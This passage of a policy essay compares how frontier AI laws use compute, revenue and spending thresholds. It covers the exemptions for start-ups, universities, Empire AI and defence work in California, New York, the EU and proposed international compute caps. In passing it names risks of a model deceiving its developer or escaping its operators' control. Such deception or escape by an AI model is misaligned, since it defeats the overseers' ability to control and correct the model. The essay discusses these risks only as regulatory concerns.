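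Supporters mainly use tiers to answer the objection that revenue is a poor guide to risk. A Californian start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP keeps its basic reporting duties and escapes only the heaviest ones. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects safety staff who report a serious danger. The duties it escapes, such as keeping a full safety framework up to date, need specialist staff all year round, whereas incident reporting takes almost no work until there is an incident.

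However, the lighter tier is weakly enforced. According to the committee, the civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that never published its transparency report would apparently not face that fine. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that, without audits, enforcement would depend on whistleblowers and incident reports. A small developer's incident reports will often come only after harm has occurred, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. For example, the developer need not report the theft of its model unless the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

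Weil and colleagues consider regular updating perhaps the most important part of an AI law. Without it, they expect a compute threshold to fail, either because large models turn out to be harmless or because better methods make smaller ones dangerous. They recognise that companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear giving agencies too much power, and state agencies may lack the necessary knowledge. They therefore recommend reviews on a fixed timetable, a named body with enough staff and outside experts, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that the body cannot extend it to ordinary chatbots.

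California adopted part of this. According to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes in either direction, whereas the FRONTIER Act's reviews could only raise its thresholds. But the department can't change the definitions itself, so a start-up with a dangerous model would keep its lighter duties until the Legislature passed a new law.

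### Why universities get separate treatment

The main argument for exempting universities is that they can independently check what AI companies say about their models. The Working Group observed that AI companies know the most about their own models' risks, and compared them with tobacco companies, which concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It used the comparison to argue for disclosure, but the comparison also supports independent research. A university team that trains its own large models can test a company's claims without the company's permission, and it has no product to protect. If the team had to spend its grant on legal compliance, the public might lose that independent check.

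Universities can rarely train models that reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The committee wrote that academic institutions, which usually study the safe use of new technologies, lack the computing power to keep pace with large developers. A cluster of 1,000 A100 chips running at full rated speed would need about ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. An academic exemption at that threshold would therefore free almost nobody today, so granting it would do little harm but is hard to call urgent. It would start to matter once a state paid for a much larger shared cluster.

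California chose to help universities with computing rather than exempt them. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would place within the University of California if possible, but planning begins only if the Legislature funds it. New York has both a shared cluster and an exemption. Supporters of New York's approach can point to the Californian university whose hospital income could make it count as a large frontier developer. The Working Group similarly warned that company-wide measures can bring in large organisations for which AI is a small part of their work.

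If universities are exempt because their research adds to public knowledge, publication is the most fitting condition for the exemption. New York's condition on intellectual property keeps a commercial developer from benefiting from the exemption, but a university that kept all its findings secret could still qualify. A stricter law could require the university to publish its safety results while letting it withhold the model.

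### What evidence would change supporters' minds

SB 53's findings, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The July version would have gone further by requiring the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal promptly after finding that less well-resourced developers might create such a risk.

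The most direct evidence would be test results showing that a company with low revenue had a model as dangerous as the market leaders' models. SB 53 does not require that company to publish such results. The July amendments would have required only large developers to report when a model first reached the developer's own threshold for a dangerous capability. The September version dropped this requirement. If California restored it and applied it to every developer above 10^26 FLOP, the state could learn of the danger before anyone was hurt, and a small developer would have to file a report only if its model reached that capability threshold.

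Figures on the cost of compliance would also help in judging the exemption. Large developers in California could provide them, since they now have to write frameworks and send summaries to the state. If compliance cost 1 or 2 per cent of the price of a training run, it would be hard to argue that a company able to pay for the run could not afford to comply. A much larger share would strengthen the case for the exemption.

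Anthropic still supports an exemption but defines it more narrowly than California did. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic repeated that duties should fall only on established frontier developers, to spare start-ups. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies the same test to much stricter rules, including independent evaluation and a government power to block a dangerous release. Unlike under the FRONTIER Act, either high revenue or high spending would be enough. The laboratory with no revenue and a $700 million training run would therefore be covered if staff and earlier experiments pushed its spending that year above $1 billion.

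## The case for exempting governments and defence work

The main reason for exempting small firms is the cost of compliance. This reason carries little weight for governments, since a defence ministry that can fund a training run of 10^26 FLOP can also afford staff to write a safety framework. Supporters of a government exemption therefore rely on four other arguments: defence lies outside some regulators' legal powers; secret work cannot go into public reports; governments already answer to parliaments, courts and voters; and a public laboratory loses no sales if it delays a dangerous model.

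These arguments support different exemptions. If a regulator has no power over defence, the exemption should cover a contractor's defence work as well as the ministry's. If the reason is that public bodies lack a commercial motive, the exemption should cover all of a public laboratory's work but no contractor's. Secrecy is a reason to keep reports confidential, but it doesn't excuse anyone from writing them.

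### The EU's exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", as the legal scholar Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). It therefore covers a targeting system that a private company builds for an army, but not a payroll system that a defence ministry builds.

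The legislators gave their reasons in *Recital 24*, which explains the law's purpose and guides the courts but creates no duties itself. They exempted national security because the Treaty on European Union leaves it to the member states alone, and because security work has its own operational needs and national rules. For military and defence work, they added that public international law is a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force.

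A 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakens the argument from legal powers. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged laws that made telecoms companies retain data for the security services. The court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, the security exception covers only what authorities do themselves, so an exclusion that also covers private companies arguably conflicts with the ruling.

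A defender could reply that the Court was stopping governments from escaping an existing EU law, and that the EU's legislators don't have to make a new law as broad as their powers allow. That seems right, but if the EU could have regulated defence contractors, a lack of power doesn't explain why it left them out. The drafting history also suggests a political choice. The Commission's original proposal excluded only military systems, and a compromise text from the member states' governments added national security, according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL).

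### Systems and models

Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems", whereas the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP fall on providers of general-purpose "models". Recital 97, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, distinguishes the two by describing a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The exclusions for research and pre-release work name both systems and models, as *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) sets out, but Article 2(3) and Recital 24 name only systems.

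Suppose a contractor trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it only to the army of one member state, which builds it into an intelligence system. On a literal reading, the army's system is outside the Act, but the contractor has placed a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market. It would have to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Selling only to one army doesn't change this, because the definition of a general-purpose model depends on the range of tasks the model can perform.

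Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, so the contractor has a good argument that an order to hand over test results for an army's model would interfere with those powers. It would also be odd to exclude the finished system while regulating the model that performs most of its functions. A court would probably accept these arguments for a model that a contractor builds only for one state's forces. They are much weaker for a commercial model sold to both the army and thousands of civilian customers, and those civilian sales bring its developer under the Act anyway.

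A ministry laboratory that trains a model and passes it only to the armed forces has arguably never placed it on the market, so it hardly needs an exclusion for models. The omission of the word "models" from the EU's exclusion therefore matters mainly to private contractors that have only defence customers. Legislators who copy the exclusion could settle the point by stating whether they mean to exempt those contractors.

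### When defence AI moves to civilian use

Under Recital 24, a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for a civilian, humanitarian or policing purpose, and that user should make sure it complies. A provider that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start, although the army's own use stays outside the Act. A civilian system that an army adopts is also exempt for that use.

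An army might lend its planning system to a flood-relief agency for two weeks. The agency would then be responsible for a system it didn't build. It could control how its staff used the system, but it would have no training records and might not know whether the model inside was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties for that model fall on whoever places it on the market, and an army that lends software to another public body has arguably not done so, so there might be nobody who owes them. If the army's contractor instead sold the model to relief agencies, it would owe the full duties as a provider. But those duties would begin only after training, so the Commission would have lost the early warning that a compute threshold can give.

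ECNL objected to the exclusion in a paper while the Act was still a draft. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, endorsed the paper. ECNL argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will serve only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally developed for national security. Governments allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement.

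The legal definitions give a developer little help. As Vogiatzoglou explains, national security and public security cover much the same interests and threats, including terrorism. The Court of Justice separates them by how serious and immediate the threat is, so a developer would have to predict at the time of sale how serious its customer's future cases will be. Security services and police forces also work together, so they are likely to share tools.

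Vogiatzoglou expects that companies selling to both civilian and national security customers will need two versions of a product, only one of which complies with the Act, and doubts that a version for national security alone would be profitable. A separate version is even less likely to be profitable for the largest models because they are expensive to train, and a developer with civilian customers would rather train one compliant model than pay for a second training run to avoid paperwork. The exclusion is likely to matter most to a state that can afford to commission its own large model.

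### American states and federal agencies

The argument from legal powers is strongest for American states. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or regulate the federal government's operations without the consent of Congress. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court decided that Kentucky could not require army bases and other federal sites to obtain state air-pollution permits, because Congress had required those sites to meet state pollution limits but had not clearly required them to obtain permits.

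New York would face the same obstacle if it required a federal laboratory to file a disclosure statement before training a frontier model. A state exemption for federal laboratories would therefore do little more than restate existing law.

Federal contractors have less protection. States can generally apply neutral laws to them, but cannot single them out for worse treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made compensation easier to claim only for federal contract workers at a nuclear site. A Californian company that trains a model for the US Air Force would therefore normally have to comply with SB 53, though it could resist a duty that obstructed its federal work, such as a requirement to publish classified test results.

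None of this limits Congress, which can regulate federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so that exclusion needs another justification, such as secrecy.

### Empire AI

New York has full power over its own public bodies, so it must have had a different reason for exempting Empire AI. Empire AI is a consortium of public and private research institutions that share a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2024 with about $400 million in public and private funding. Its founding members include the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University. It was set up to give academic researchers computing power that otherwise only large companies can afford.

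The most likely reason the law names Empire AI is its legal form. A consortium of universities is not itself an accredited university, so the academic exemption might not cover a model that Empire AI trained in its own name. Researchers could then have lost their exemption by moving a project from a campus computer to the shared one. Another reason is that the state would have been paying for both the computing and compliance with its own law.

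At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about a sixth of the consortium's initial funding. The consortium could afford this, but it would take a large share of a budget that also has to build a centre and serve many institutions. The exemption covers the organisation rather than a particular project, so it would still apply if a later and much larger cluster made such runs routine. New York attaches an intellectual property condition to its university exemption, and this condition is at least as important for a shared cluster, where several institutions and their commercial partners may have a claim on the same model.

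### Secrecy and separate oversight

A published safety report on a military model could show an enemy what the model can do and how to make it fail. This is a good reason not to publish the report, but a regulator could still read it. California's confidential risk summaries already work this way, and so would the FRONTIER Act's delay for secret government contracts.

Defenders can answer that a civilian regulator may lack staff with security clearance, and that an office holding reports on several military models would be an obvious target for spies. They usually propose separate oversight instead. Many democracies already have parliamentary intelligence committees, inspectors general and courts that can hear evidence in private. A defence laboratory could be required to give such bodies the usual test results and incident reports, provided the reviewers had clearance and did not answer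 to the laboratory's commanders.

EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article by ECNL, opposes blanket exemptions for military and security systems and calls for risk and impact assessments before and during their use. These assessments can be thorough even if they are classified. The remaining dispute is over who reads them and whether that person can stop the project.

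Existing oversight bodies may not be ready for the task. They mostly check whether an agency acted lawfully and spent its money properly, and judging whether a model could deceive its operators takes different expertise. They also depend heavily on the agency for information, and the public has to trust that the review took place. A later section examines how much trust governments have earned when they exempted themselves from other safety laws.

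Defenders also point to the law of war. *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) considers the EU's exclusion justified because rules for lethal autonomous weapons should be international, not regional. This is a strong argument about how armies use AI in combat, but a weaker one for exemptions from compute thresholds, because the law of war does little to prevent the theft of a model's weights or to stop a model from escaping its operators' control during a test. Both can happen as easily in a ministry's data centre as in a company's.

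ECNL described the draft Act's requirements as very basic, mostly a matter of making systems accurate, robust and secure, and warned that dropping them would put unreliable systems into the most sensitive settings. It proposed limiting the exclusion to military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and wanted security work already covered by EU law to remain so. The legislators adopted a broader exclusion.

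Data protection law fills part of the gap. According to Vogiatzoglou, it still applies when an agency relies on personal data that private companies or the police collected, even if the AI Act doesn't. A security service that trains a model on telecoms records would therefore have duties about the data, but none about the model's dangerous capabilities.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it and contains no compute threshold.

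The convention excludes national defence altogether. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou finds even this limited exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. States that have ratified that older treaty remain liable under it if their security services use AI to violate human rights.

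The AI convention places its firmest duties on public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks but may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking other suitable measures. A contractor that builds a benefits system for a welfare ministry is covered because it acts on the ministry's behalf. If it builds a system for the army, it is outside the convention, and if it sells to shops, its duties depend on which measures the state chose.

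Human rights treaties exist mainly to restrain governments, which can imprison people or cut off their benefits. The American state laws have almost the opposite priorities. They place the heaviest duties on large commercial developers, and New York exempts a state-backed consortium. Compute thresholds are concerned with what a model can do, whoever uses it, and on that view a ministry's model needs the same checks as a company's.

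### International caps and a joint public laboratory

Some researchers want a worldwide ban on training above a certain amount of compute. An exemption from such a ban is far more valuable than relief from paperwork, because its holder can build models that nobody else may build.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would allow only a single international laboratory to exceed a compute cap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They suggest a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American states' threshold. The laboratory would start with models at existing levels of capability and move on to stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

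Their case is that the market rewards developers for skipping safer designs, which may perform less well. A laboratory with no rivals could accept the lower performance. Miotti (2023) argues in *Taking control* that MAGIC could do its research without joining a race because the cap would prevent anyone else from competing. This supports one joint laboratory much better than several national ones. A national laboratory has no shareholders, but its government may fear that another country will overtake it, and that fear can also lead people to cut corners on safety.

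Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. They also acknowledge that MAGIC might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models. If those methods leaked, others could use them to make the largest models far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, which would make it harder for outsiders to check its safety claims. The proposal does not address whether states would agree to such a ban.

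A draft treaty from the same year, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), is stricter as written. It would have states prohibit "civilian or military" development above 10^24 FLOP. (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) credits the treaty to Miotti and Wasil jointly.) States would also negotiate to create an agency that enforces the cap and does research on very powerful systems. The treaty does not expressly permit this agency to exceed the cap, although the agency could lift the cap for everyone once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The state hosting the agency would itself have promised to prohibit training above the cap. *Taking control* describes an exemption for MAGIC and calls this treaty a step towards it, so a final version would need a clause stating whether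 the agency may exceed the cap.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose no exemption for a public laboratory. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a very advanced AI reliably follow human values, and a public laboratory's better motives would not change that. They mention a jointly monitored development project only as one of the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions later.

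The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP for governments and everyone under their jurisdiction, with no military exemption. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP. A technical body could authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The United States and China could each veto its decisions, so neither could obtain an exception for its own military without the other's consent.

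| Proposal | Who may train above 10^24 FLOP | Military work |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, in Hausenloy and colleagues and in *Taking control* | MAGIC alone | No exemption for national forces |
| Miotti's draft treaty | Nobody, unless the agency raises or lifts the cap | Expressly banned above the cap |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Developers with an exception for a particular activity | Same ban; less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |

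Scher and colleagues use inspections to deal with military secrecy. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval on site from American and Chinese inspectors, who could not take data away. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might see this as unfair, which could weaken support for the agreement. Armies would probably also not readily let a rival's officials review their training code, even under supervision.

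A full exemption for defence would probably make a cap impossible to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips or more, but might miss smaller ones. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 of these chips would perform 10^24 operations in about three days. If a military site of that size were exempt from inspection, other countries could find it but could not tell whether the armed forces were using it to train a model above the cap.

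## The case against exemptions and for regulating the company

Under SB 53, two developers with identical models can have different duties because one has higher revenue. Some critics argue that if a compute threshold identifies dangerous models, it should apply in full to everyone who crosses it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to the companies that spend the most on AI instead of using a compute threshold.

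### Revenue and danger

SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk, which a Lawfare article on the law describes as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by evading its developer's control. That definition doesn't depend on the developer's sales. *More on SB 53*, which appeared in the newsletter Out of Control shortly before the bill passed, objects that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. A start-up may even be less able to keep the model safe, since it has fewer people to test it and guard its weights.

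Lawfare interprets the revenue test as singling out the developers with the most powerful and riskiest systems. The test does this only while the companies with the highest sales also have the most capable models. Revenue roughly tracks how many people use a model, and a fault in a widely used model can do more damage at once. But a model with few users could still be dangerous, because it takes only one malicious user to make a bioweapon.

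*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's Working Group, recommends matching a threshold to the law's purpose. It suggests basing the threshold on staff numbers or revenue if the aim is to shelter start-ups, on test results if the aim is to prevent misuse, and on measures of use if the aim is to prevent widespread disruption. Legislators later drew on the report for SB 53. That law is mainly about misuse and loss of control, but its second test is suited to sheltering start-ups. As an example of what such a test can miss, the report cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that it describes as a small developer with a hugely influential model.

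The revenue test can also pick out the wrong large companies, because it counts sales unrelated to AI. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital groups. Any of them would take on the full duties if it trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. It concedes that almost none will, because licensing someone else's model is much cheaper. The harm is therefore small for now, and legislators could remove it by counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic's June 2026 framework does.

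Outsourcing is a more serious problem. *More on SB 53* warns that size limits favour large buyers who can leave the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue pays a start-up $100 million to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, enough to cover Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for chip rental. The start-up's revenue stays below $500 million, and the bank does not control it, so the two are not affiliates and neither would need a safety framework. California could argue that the bank is itself a developer, because SB 53 covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. The bank would answer that the start-up made the decisions and used the chips.

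*More on SB 53* argues that a bank that licenses a finished model and fine-tunes it has no duties under the bill, because the bank did not use 10^26 FLOP itself. A reader disputed this in the comments, noting that the bill counts the compute from the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the reader's interpretation, all of that compute would count toward the bank's total, making it a large frontier developer after a few days' work. Although the wording is ambiguous, a court would probably prefer the newsletter's interpretation, because the reader's would impose the heaviest duties on thousands of ordinary businesses.

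LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, responds to complaints about thresholds by arguing that most risks vary continuously and that governments in every field draw lines through them anyway. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is as dangerous as one just above the threshold. It is a weaker defense of the revenue test, because compute at least correlates with capability, whereas supporters of the revenue test defend it mainly as a way to spare start-ups.

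*More on SB 53* argues that the risks are small, that the bill would do little to reduce them, and that its costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. It doesn't conclude that California should extend the full duties to start-ups. The argument that revenue is irrelevant to danger shows only that developers with equally capable models should have the same duties. It supports requiring a safety framework from every developer above the threshold if frameworks prevent accidents, or repealing the requirement for everyone if they are just paperwork.

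### A rule based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace before Ball joined the White House science office. They give sample wording for an "entity-based" trigger, which would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models would count, so a retailer's sales and a bank's fraud-detection software would not. They offer the wording and the figure as illustrations and mention several variations, such as counting only spending on compute.

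Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs product by product. A bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so many of the rules for banks apply to the institution. An AI developer keeps changing, running and guarding its models after release, so their safety also depends on the company's procedures.

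Some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method that would make any model far more powerful. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own a very capable model with no information about pathogens and a weak one with a great deal, which together could do things neither could do alone. A law that regulates each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

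Regulating the company would also change when reports are due. A smaller developer in California can avoid its transparency report by keeping its model in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it trains, stores or runs. The regulator would not have to decide whether an updated model was a new one, and an unreleased model would appear in the next report.

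### Their case against a compute threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it improved as it used more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Compute still identifies most frontier models, as Mertens and colleagues found, but these small models show how a developer can fall below the threshold without trying to avoid it.

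How to count compute is also open to argument. Training after the main run used to take about 1 per cent of the total, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Much of this training depends on practice material that other models generate. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run, 1.2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on generating the practice material. The total is 1.02 × 10^26 if generating the material counts and 9.2 × 10^25 if it does not, so the developer's legal status under a 10^26 threshold depends on that accounting choice.

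Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as failed runs that a developer restarts, models that keep learning after release, and a small model whose design came from a larger one. They worry that each state will settle these questions differently, that companies will exploit the gaps, and that regulators will spend their time auditing training records instead of examining risks. They don't claim that legislators can't settle the questions.

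*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) shows that detailed rules for counting compute are possible. It recommends including data preparation, repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project, because developers could otherwise hide large parts of their work. It also accepts reasonable estimates, so developers don't have to log every operation. If every state adopted the same rules, that would address much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about inconsistency, but o1-mini would still be below the threshold.

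Ball had made an economic version of the argument in 2024, in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is a cost, so developers already want to use less of it, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason. A company rarely wants to become smaller, so he expected a threshold based on company size to be harder to escape by shrinking. However, research spending is a cost too, and a developer that finds a cheaper way to train could bring its spending below $1 billion. Ball's point holds better for companies in a race, which tend to put what they save into the next model.

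Measuring spending also raises accounting questions. A laboratory might buy $3 billion of chips in 2027 and train its largest model on them in 2029. If the law counts the money when it is spent, the laboratory is covered in 2027 and 2028 but possibly not in 2029. If accountants spread the purchase over five years, it adds $600 million a year, and a laboratory with $300 million of other research costs never reaches the $1 billion threshold. The sample wording does not say which method applies. The choice matters a great deal for a laboratory near the threshold but little for a company that spends $20 billion a year, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect only five to ten American companies to be at the frontier.

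### Three developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for hybrid triggers. A law could cover every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulate the whole company, including its security and hiring. It could also require both a large model and high spending, or accept either. They think a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds. SB 53 is already a hybrid of sorts, since it regulates the internal procedures of companies that have both a large model and high revenue.

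Three invented developers show how much the choice matters:

- The rich laboratory is the one with no revenue and a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The run cost $700 million, and staff and experiments bring its research spending that year to $1.5 billion.
- The state laboratory belongs to a science ministry and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The ministry publishes a single figure of $6 billion for all its research.
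- The imitator spends $60 million a year. It trained its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on answers from a leading company's model, a technique called distillation. Its model performs about as well as the best did nine months ago.

The table assumes that each law covers public bodies. Its last row adapts a definition from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies. The paper counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

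| Trigger for the full duties | Rich laboratory | State laboratory | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No; lighter duties only | No; lighter duties only | No |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion a year in AI research | Yes | Only if someone can establish its spending | No |
| Hybrid: above 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
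| Hybrid: above 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in AI research | Yes | Only if someone can establish its spending | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026: above 10^25 FLOP, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Yes | Only if someone can establish its spending | No |
| Performance within a year of the best | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested |

The example of the rich laboratory best supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Their sample rule would cover the laboratory as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion, possibly before it had trained anything, whereas California's rule would not cover it until it had sales. But if the laboratory cut its spending to $300 million the following year and kept it there, it would leave the regime a year later, even if it were still running the same model. A rule for anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would still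 cover it. The laboratory would also escape the spending rule if it spent only $200 million on top of the training run, for a total of $900 million. The hybrid rule, which covers developers that meet either test, would solve both problems.

Spending is a poor measure for the state laboratory, even if the ministry is honest. The defence ministry might own the chips, a state utility might supply free electricity, and universities might pay the researchers, leaving very little in the laboratory's own accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about businesses and don't discuss this case. Legislators could value everything the laboratory uses at market prices, as the AI Kill Switch Act does when it prices training compute at cloud rates, but an inspector would still need records from several ministries. Compute is easier to establish from the chips and their running time, but according to *Hardware-Level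 Governance of AI Compute*, regulators can't independently confirm that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

Every input-based trigger in the table misses the imitator. Lowering the compute threshold to catch it would also bring in many harmless models. An alternative is to count the larger "teacher" model from which it learned, an approach that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours. If the teacher's whole training run counted, the imitator would be far above 10^26 FLOP, but so would any small business that distilled a modest customer-service model from the same teacher. Legislators would then have a much better reason to exempt small firms than they have now. The same paper would leave openly available resources out of the count, so an imitator that learned from an open model might escape anyway.

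Performance is the only trigger in the table that applies directly to the imitator. The Working Group notes that outsiders can repeat a test on a released model but can't easily check a developer's training compute. However, test results come late, and a developer can keep its model in-house and decline to test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous test results brought a company under the law, companies would have a reason not to look for them. General test scores create less of this problem because companies publish them to attract customers, but a specialised biology model could be dangerous and still score poorly. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests that a law could use several triggers, any one of which would be enough, with one for general performance and others for particular dangers.

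### Splitting the spending, and models behind the frontier

A company that wants to avoid a $1 billion limit could create two subsidiaries and have each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that this would be easy to notice.

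The second part of this answer is persuasive for well-known companies, which could hardly hide half of their research. The first part depends on how the rule is drafted. The sample rule refers to "an individual or entity" without mentioning affiliates, so a regulator would have to persuade a court to count the two subsidiaries together. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both expressly count affiliates, and a spending rule could do the same. It would still not cover the bank and the start-up, which are separate companies linked by a contract.

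Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, a model well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover that model's developer. They concede they do not have "any very good answer". If only a manageable number of lagging companies had such models, legislators could write a separate rule for them. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models.

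Their concession reveals a disagreement about what the law is for. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want governments to learn about new dangers where they first appear, and a high spending limit keeps governments focused there. People who think a model is equally dangerous whoever trained it want the law to apply at a fixed level of danger. As compute gets cheaper, a spending limit may not cover developers who repeat the rich laboratory's training run, although their models will be just as capable of causing harm. A compute threshold will still cover them. Anthropic uses a compute threshold in its framework but accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

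### Factual questions behind the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk justifies burdening a small company. But supporters of exemptions, their critics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how developers will behave.

The first disagreement is over whether firms hold back or rearrange their affairs to stay below a legal limit. If many do, a revenue test does more harm than leaving a few start-ups unsupervised, because it also changes how larger companies grow and report their sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would have the same problem, since a company can also keep its spending just under $1 billion. If avoidance is rare, or mostly bookkeeping that auditors can correct, either kind of limit is easier to defend.

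It is also uncertain whether regulators can count related companies together, as Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all assume. Rules on affiliates might work for subsidiaries but fail for contractors, universities and investors with small stakes. In that case, legislators would need rules that track the training run or the finished model as well as the company's ownership. Much would also depend on who does the counting. The Working Group points to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and warns that such rules can fail because so few companies comply.

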